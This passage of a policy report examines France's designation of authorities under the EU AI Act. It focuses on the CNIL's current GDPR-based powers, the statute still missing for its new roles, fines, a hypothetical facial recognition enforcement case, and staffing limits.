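The government divided coordination between two directorates of the economy ministry. The DGCCRF would handle daily coordination, serve as the single point of contact, and represent the French market surveillance authorities in a subgroup of the EU's AI Board. The DGE would handle strategy and represent France on the Board itself, where member states advise the Commission and try to apply the Act consistently. The DGE would also host the liaison office that EU product-safety law requires.

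ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, and PEReN, a government unit that analyses digital platforms and algorithms, would help the authorities test systems. Sharing the two bodies' staff would spare each authority from recruiting its own specialists, who are scarce and expensive. De Mercey and Ravier had already recommended making PEReN central to digital regulation while preserving its neutrality, and giving priority to regulators' requests on certain subjects. With 17 authorities sharing the same experts, France would probably need a similar rule for AI.

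### The precedent of the Digital Services Act

Arcom, the DGCCRF and the CNIL, three of the main authorities, already work together under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Arcom's *Convention encadrant la coopération pour la mise en œuvre du règlement* (2024), an agreement the three signed on 27 June 2024, sets out how they cooperate. Arcom is the coordinator and supervises most of the duties that fall to France. The DGCCRF supervises online marketplaces' duties to consumers. The CNIL enforces certain advertising rules, including the ban on targeting minors through profiling.

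The agreement deals with many of the practical problems that the AI scheme would create. The authorities must share relevant information and forward complaints to whichever authority is competent. When one opens an investigation, the others may take part with its consent. Their staff meet at least every three months, and the authorities hold a strategic meeting at least once a year. The agreement is based on a law of May 2024 that designated the three authorities and allowed them to share information, so a comparable agreement on AI would also need a legal basis.

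The CNIL and the DGCCRF are also used to working together. They first signed a cooperation agreement in 2011 and updated it in 2019 and November 2024, according to De Mercey and Ravier and to Renaissance Numérique. Their cooperation includes joint inspections and shared investigative tools. This experience should help with social scoring, the one prohibited practice they would supervise together.

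### A ministry directorate among independent authorities

The one major difference between the two arrangements is that Arcom is independent of the government, whereas the DGCCRF belongs to the economy ministry and helps shape economic policy. Renaissance Numérique suggested that independent authorities may be uncomfortable working with a group of directorates drawn almost entirely from that ministry, whose political priorities may differ from theirs.

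The DGCCRF has practical advantages as coordinator. It has experience of checking products, which the CNIL largely lacks, and its own list covers products, consumer practices and transparency duties. Its coordinating role also need not give it control over the CNIL, whose independent status would prevent the DGCCRF from telling it whom to inspect or fine. The 2024 agreement similarly specifies that Arcom has no hierarchical authority over the DGCCRF or the CNIL.

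As coordinator, the DGCCRF can still influence enforcement, because the CNIL would have to go through it to ask the AI Office to look into a suspected infringement. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* points out that the Act does not explicitly define the tasks of a single point of contact. French law should therefore make clear that the DGCCRF must forward such requests even if it disagrees with them.

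A similar difficulty arises in Brussels, where the DGE would speak for France if the AI Board discussed how to apply the ban on emotion recognition at work, although the CNIL alone would enforce that ban. Under the 2024 agreement, Arcom must tell the CNIL in advance about items on the European Board for Digital Services' agenda that concern it and invite its analysis, and the CNIL may attend when the board discusses matters within its powers. The same rules would suit the AI Board, which can invite other national authorities to its meetings. They would matter most for police and border systems, where the CNIL would supervise the government to which the DGE and the DGCCRF belong.

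## What the CNIL can enforce now, and what needs a statute

The government's division of enforcement work has no legal force without an act of Parliament. The CNIL can already act against many AI systems, but only as far as data protection law allows.

### The missing law

The government first planned to use the DDADUE bill of November 2025 to designate the AI Act's authorities. The bill adapts French law to EU law in many fields and names the French authorities for several other EU regulations. But according to *EU AI Act Implementation*, the government removed the AI Act provisions before submitting the bill. The Sénat, the upper house, adopted the rest at first reading on 18 February 2026 (Sénat, *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne*, 2026).

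The government does not appear to have explained the removal publicly. *EU AI Act Implementation* cites only a headline from the French news service Contexte, according to which France, pressed by transposition deadlines, would finish regulating AI later. This is plausible because directives generally need national legislation to take full effect, whereas the AI Act is a regulation and binds companies without any French law. In January 2026, Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI and digital affairs, presented her priorities to members of the Assemblée nationale. Her opening statement covered a cybersecurity bill and a planned ban on social media for under-15s, but not the AI Act's authorities, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 41* (2026).

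In May 2026, the trade press described the CNIL as already designated, while Denis wrote in the CNIL's annual report that its new roles still needed Parliament's confirmation. The accounts differ because France has designated the CNIL only as a fundamental-rights authority. Article 77 gives powers to public bodies that already protect such rights, so the government only had to identify them and notify the Commission. Market surveillance is a new power for the CNIL, and under a 2017 organic law only Parliament can set the powers of an independent administrative authority.

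In the annual report, the CNIL's secretary-general and his deputy wrote that Parliament was examining the scheme, but the government had taken it out of the DDADUE bill and they did not name another bill. No later designation law has been found, so the position is certain only up to May 2026.

The government has also created an AI authority, Ariane, by decree, but it has a different job. It takes over from the state's digital directorate and shapes how public institutions use AI, according to Telecompaper's *French govt establishes new authority for AI and digital systems*.

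### The four roles

Denis listed four roles for the CNIL in AI regulation. They differ greatly in what the CNIL can do with them today.

| Role | Main legal basis | Usable today? |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | GDPR and the French law of 1978 | Yes |
| Fundamental-rights authority | Article 77 of the AI Act | Barely |
| Supervisor of prohibited practices | Articles 5 and 74 of the AI Act | No |
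| Market surveillance authority for high-risk systems | Articles 74 and 79 of the AI Act | No |

If the documentation the CNIL obtains as a fundamental-rights authority does not show whether a system has violated someone's rights, the CNIL can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test.

This role is almost useless for now because companies do not have to produce the documentation for Annex III systems until December 2027, and France has no market surveillance authority to organise the test. The Commission's proposal for the AI Omnibus would have made the CNIL more dependent on such an authority by also routing requests for documents through it.

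The lack of a statute matters most for prohibited practices, because the original bans already apply. A person harmed by a banned system can invoke the bans in a French court, but the CNIL cannot open a case under Article 5 or impose the AI Act's fines. If an employer used cameras to read its employees' emotions, the CNIL would have to show that the employer had broken the GDPR, for example because the filming was disproportionate. The ban would still help the CNIL indirectly, since an employer can hardly claim a "legitimate interest" under the GDPR in doing something another law forbids.

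### What the GDPR already reaches

Before the AI Act existed, the CNIL punished a practice that the Act now bans. The American company Clearview AI had collected more than 20 billion images from the web to build a search engine for faces. In November 2021 the CNIL ordered it to stop collecting images of people in France and to delete those it held. Clearview did not reply, and in October 2022 the CNIL fined it €20 million for processing the images without a legal basis, ignoring people's rights and failing to cooperate. The CNIL added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not shown that it had complied. The decisions were hard to enforce because Clearview had no establishment in the EU, and new powers under the AI Act would not remove that difficulty.

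The GDPR also covers decisions that software makes about workers. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained to the CNIL on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers, partly about automated decisions that disconnected drivers from the platform temporarily or permanently. The case ended in a fine of €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers, according to the CNIL's notice of 24 August 2026, *Décisions automatisées*.

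The Dutch data protection authority imposed that fine, in cooperation with the CNIL. Under the GDPR, the authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases, and Uber's is in Amsterdam. The AI Act has no such lead authority. It classifies systems that decide whether to end a working relationship as high-risk. Once the high-risk rules apply, the CNIL could itself investigate such a system used in France, if a statute gave it the power.

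The CNIL can also act against public bodies. In May 2025 it declared that a system the city of Nice used to detect cars parked illegally outside schools was unlawful. The city went to court, and in January 2026 the Conseil d'État sided with the CNIL, holding that French law allowed cameras on public roads but not systematic automated analysis of their images. The CNIL also warned a university that planned to record students during remote exams, telling it to carry out an impact assessment and give the students precise information.

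### What it cannot reach

The GDPR does not apply to a system that uses no personal data, however dangerous it is. It also places few obligations on companies that only make software. If a vendor sells a recruitment tool that employers run on their own servers, each employer is responsible for its candidates' data. The CNIL could order each employer to stop using a faulty tool, but it could not order the vendor to withdraw it from sale. It might have a case against the vendor over the training data, but that would not necessarily fix the fault.

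A market surveillance authority can go directly to the vendor. It can also act on poor testing or missing documentation without first identifying a person whose data was misused.

### Fines under the two laws

The AI Act's highest fines exceed those of the GDPR, but its maximum fines for some breaches do not. Each maximum in the table is the fixed amount or the percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

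| Type of breach | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Most serious | €20 million or 4%, for breaches of basic principles or people's rights | €35 million or 7%, for prohibited practices |
| Other main duties | €10 million or 2%, for example on security or impact assessments | €15 million or 3%, for most duties on high-risk systems and transparency |
| Misleading information to authorities | No separate category | €7.5 million or 1% |

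For small companies, the AI Act applies the lower of the two amounts instead. For a large company that unlawfully lets software dismiss workers, the GDPR's maximum fine is higher, at 4% of turnover compared with 3% under the AI Act. In this kind of case, the AI Act would therefore add more to the CNIL's powers over the product than to the fines it can impose.

Most CNIL fines are far below these limits. Of its 83 sanctions in 2025, 67 came from a simplified procedure that caps fines at €20,000.

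France must also decide whether the AI Act's fines will apply to the state. Article 99 leaves each country to decide how far authorities may fine public bodies, and the French data protection law does not let the CNIL fine the state. If Parliament copied that exemption, the CNIL could not fine the national police for misusing a high-risk system, although policing would be one of the main areas it would oversee.

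### The bans of December 2026

The AI Omnibus's bans on AI for non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. The French scheme does not cover them, and no later public document appears to name a supervisor for them.

Each of the three main authorities could claim responsibility for AI tools that generate sexual or child abuse images. Arcom and the DGCCRF would share enforcement of the transparency rules for deepfakes under the scheme, and the CNIL has expertise in personal data. The CNIL could already use the GDPR against an app that turns photographs of real people into sexual images, because the photographs are personal data. It would have more difficulty using the GDPR against a tool that generates abuse images of children who do not exist.

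### A faulty facial recognition system in 2028

Suppose Parliament has enacted the scheme and a French company starts selling a new facial recognition system to the police in early 2028. Officers use it to compare faces in recorded footage with a database of suspects. The system wrongly links a man to a burglary, and he complains to the CNIL, which supervises biometric systems. The case would proceed under the following articles of the AI Act.

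| Step | Article | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 85 | The man reports a suspected infringement, and the CNIL takes it into account in its surveillance work. |
| Access to documents | 74(12) and (13) | The vendor hands over the technical documentation and the data it used for training and testing. The CNIL can demand source code only as a last resort. |
| Testing | 79(2) | The CNIL evaluates the system against the Act's requirements, for instance by running it on labelled photographs and comparing the rate of false matches with the rate the vendor declared. |
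| Corrective order | 79(2) | If the system fails, the CNIL orders the vendor to correct, withdraw or recall it, within 15 working days at most. |
| First notice to other states | 79(3) | If the problem extends beyond France, the CNIL informs the Commission and the other member states. |
| Withdrawal | 79(5) | If the vendor does not act adequately, the CNIL takes the system off the French market provisionally and notifies the Commission and the other states. |
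| Objections | 79(8) and 81 | Other states and the Commission have three months to object. Without an objection, the measure stands and the other states must take similar action. Otherwise the Commission decides. |
| Fine | 99(4) | The vendor risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover. |

A vendor would have 15 working days to correct the fault. It could hardly collect new photographs, retrain its model and test it again in that time, so it would probably have to suspend sales while it did the work.

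The procedure does more for the public than for the man. It does not erase the false match, and he would need to use data protection law to have that done. He would also be in a weaker position as a complainant than under the GDPR, which lets people challenge in court how an authority handled their complaint. Of the 89 court challenges brought against the CNIL in 2025, 53 concerned complaints it had closed.

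The CNIL might also have approved the system. When a biometric system bought by a police force needs an outside assessment, Article 43 gives this task to the market surveillance authority. Denis said in the annual report that the CNIL would certify compliance in certain cases. The CNIL would then have to investigate a product it had certified, so it would be wise to give the two tasks to separate teams.

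### Staff and money

A case like this needs engineers to test the system, lawyers to defend the order and people who know how the police work. The CNIL's AI department has six people and would need help from other departments, but they are busy too. Complaints reached a record in 2025, more than 10% above 2024, and about 50 people handle both these complaints and requests to check police and intelligence files.

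The budget has not kept up with these duties. The CNIL gained six posts in 2025, although the state's provisional five-year budget had planned for ten. Three went to complaints, inspections and sanctions, and the other three to communication, public information and similar work. The AI department therefore got none. In 2026 the CNIL received no new posts. Its operating budget is €4.2 million, of which only about €500,000 is free for new projects.

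Denis had told members of the Assemblée nationale in December 2025 that she was worried the CNIL could not fully meet the demands on it without more resources (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 24*, 2025). The CNIL will also have more work under the GDPR, because new procedural rules for cross-border complaints apply from April 2027, eight months before the AI Act's main high-risk rules.

Some of the pressure on the CNIL has eased because people can now apply directly to the tax authorities to see their entry in the national register of bank accounts. Until January 2025, they had to go through the CNIL, and these requests made up 27,492 of the 32,262 indirect access files it closed that year. The CNIL has also begun to set stricter priorities, and in 2025 it formed a working group to learn from existing market surveillance authorities.

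Complaints would be an uneven guide to where AI needs checking. In 2025, 23% of complaints to the CNIL concerned work, 1% education and training, and 1% policing and other core state functions. People can complain about a camera above their desk, but they seldom know that an algorithm has assessed them at a border. Where complaints are rare, the CNIL would have to choose its own targets, and it may not have the staff to do so while also handling complaints.

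The government's answer is to let the authorities share ANSSI's and PEReN's technical experts, and there is some evidence that this can work. Since June 2025 the two bodies have been working with the CNIL and the research institute Inria on PANAME, a project to develop software that checks whether an AI model processes personal data. It could give the CNIL a tool it would have struggled to build alone.

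Shared experts would help most with testing in the facial recognition case. The CNIL would still need its own staff to handle the complaint, draft the order, hear the vendor and defend the decision in court. When it tests a system that the police use, it would also need enough engineers of its own to design the test and judge the results. ANSSI and PEReN are government services, so the CNIL would otherwise depend on one part of the state to check another.
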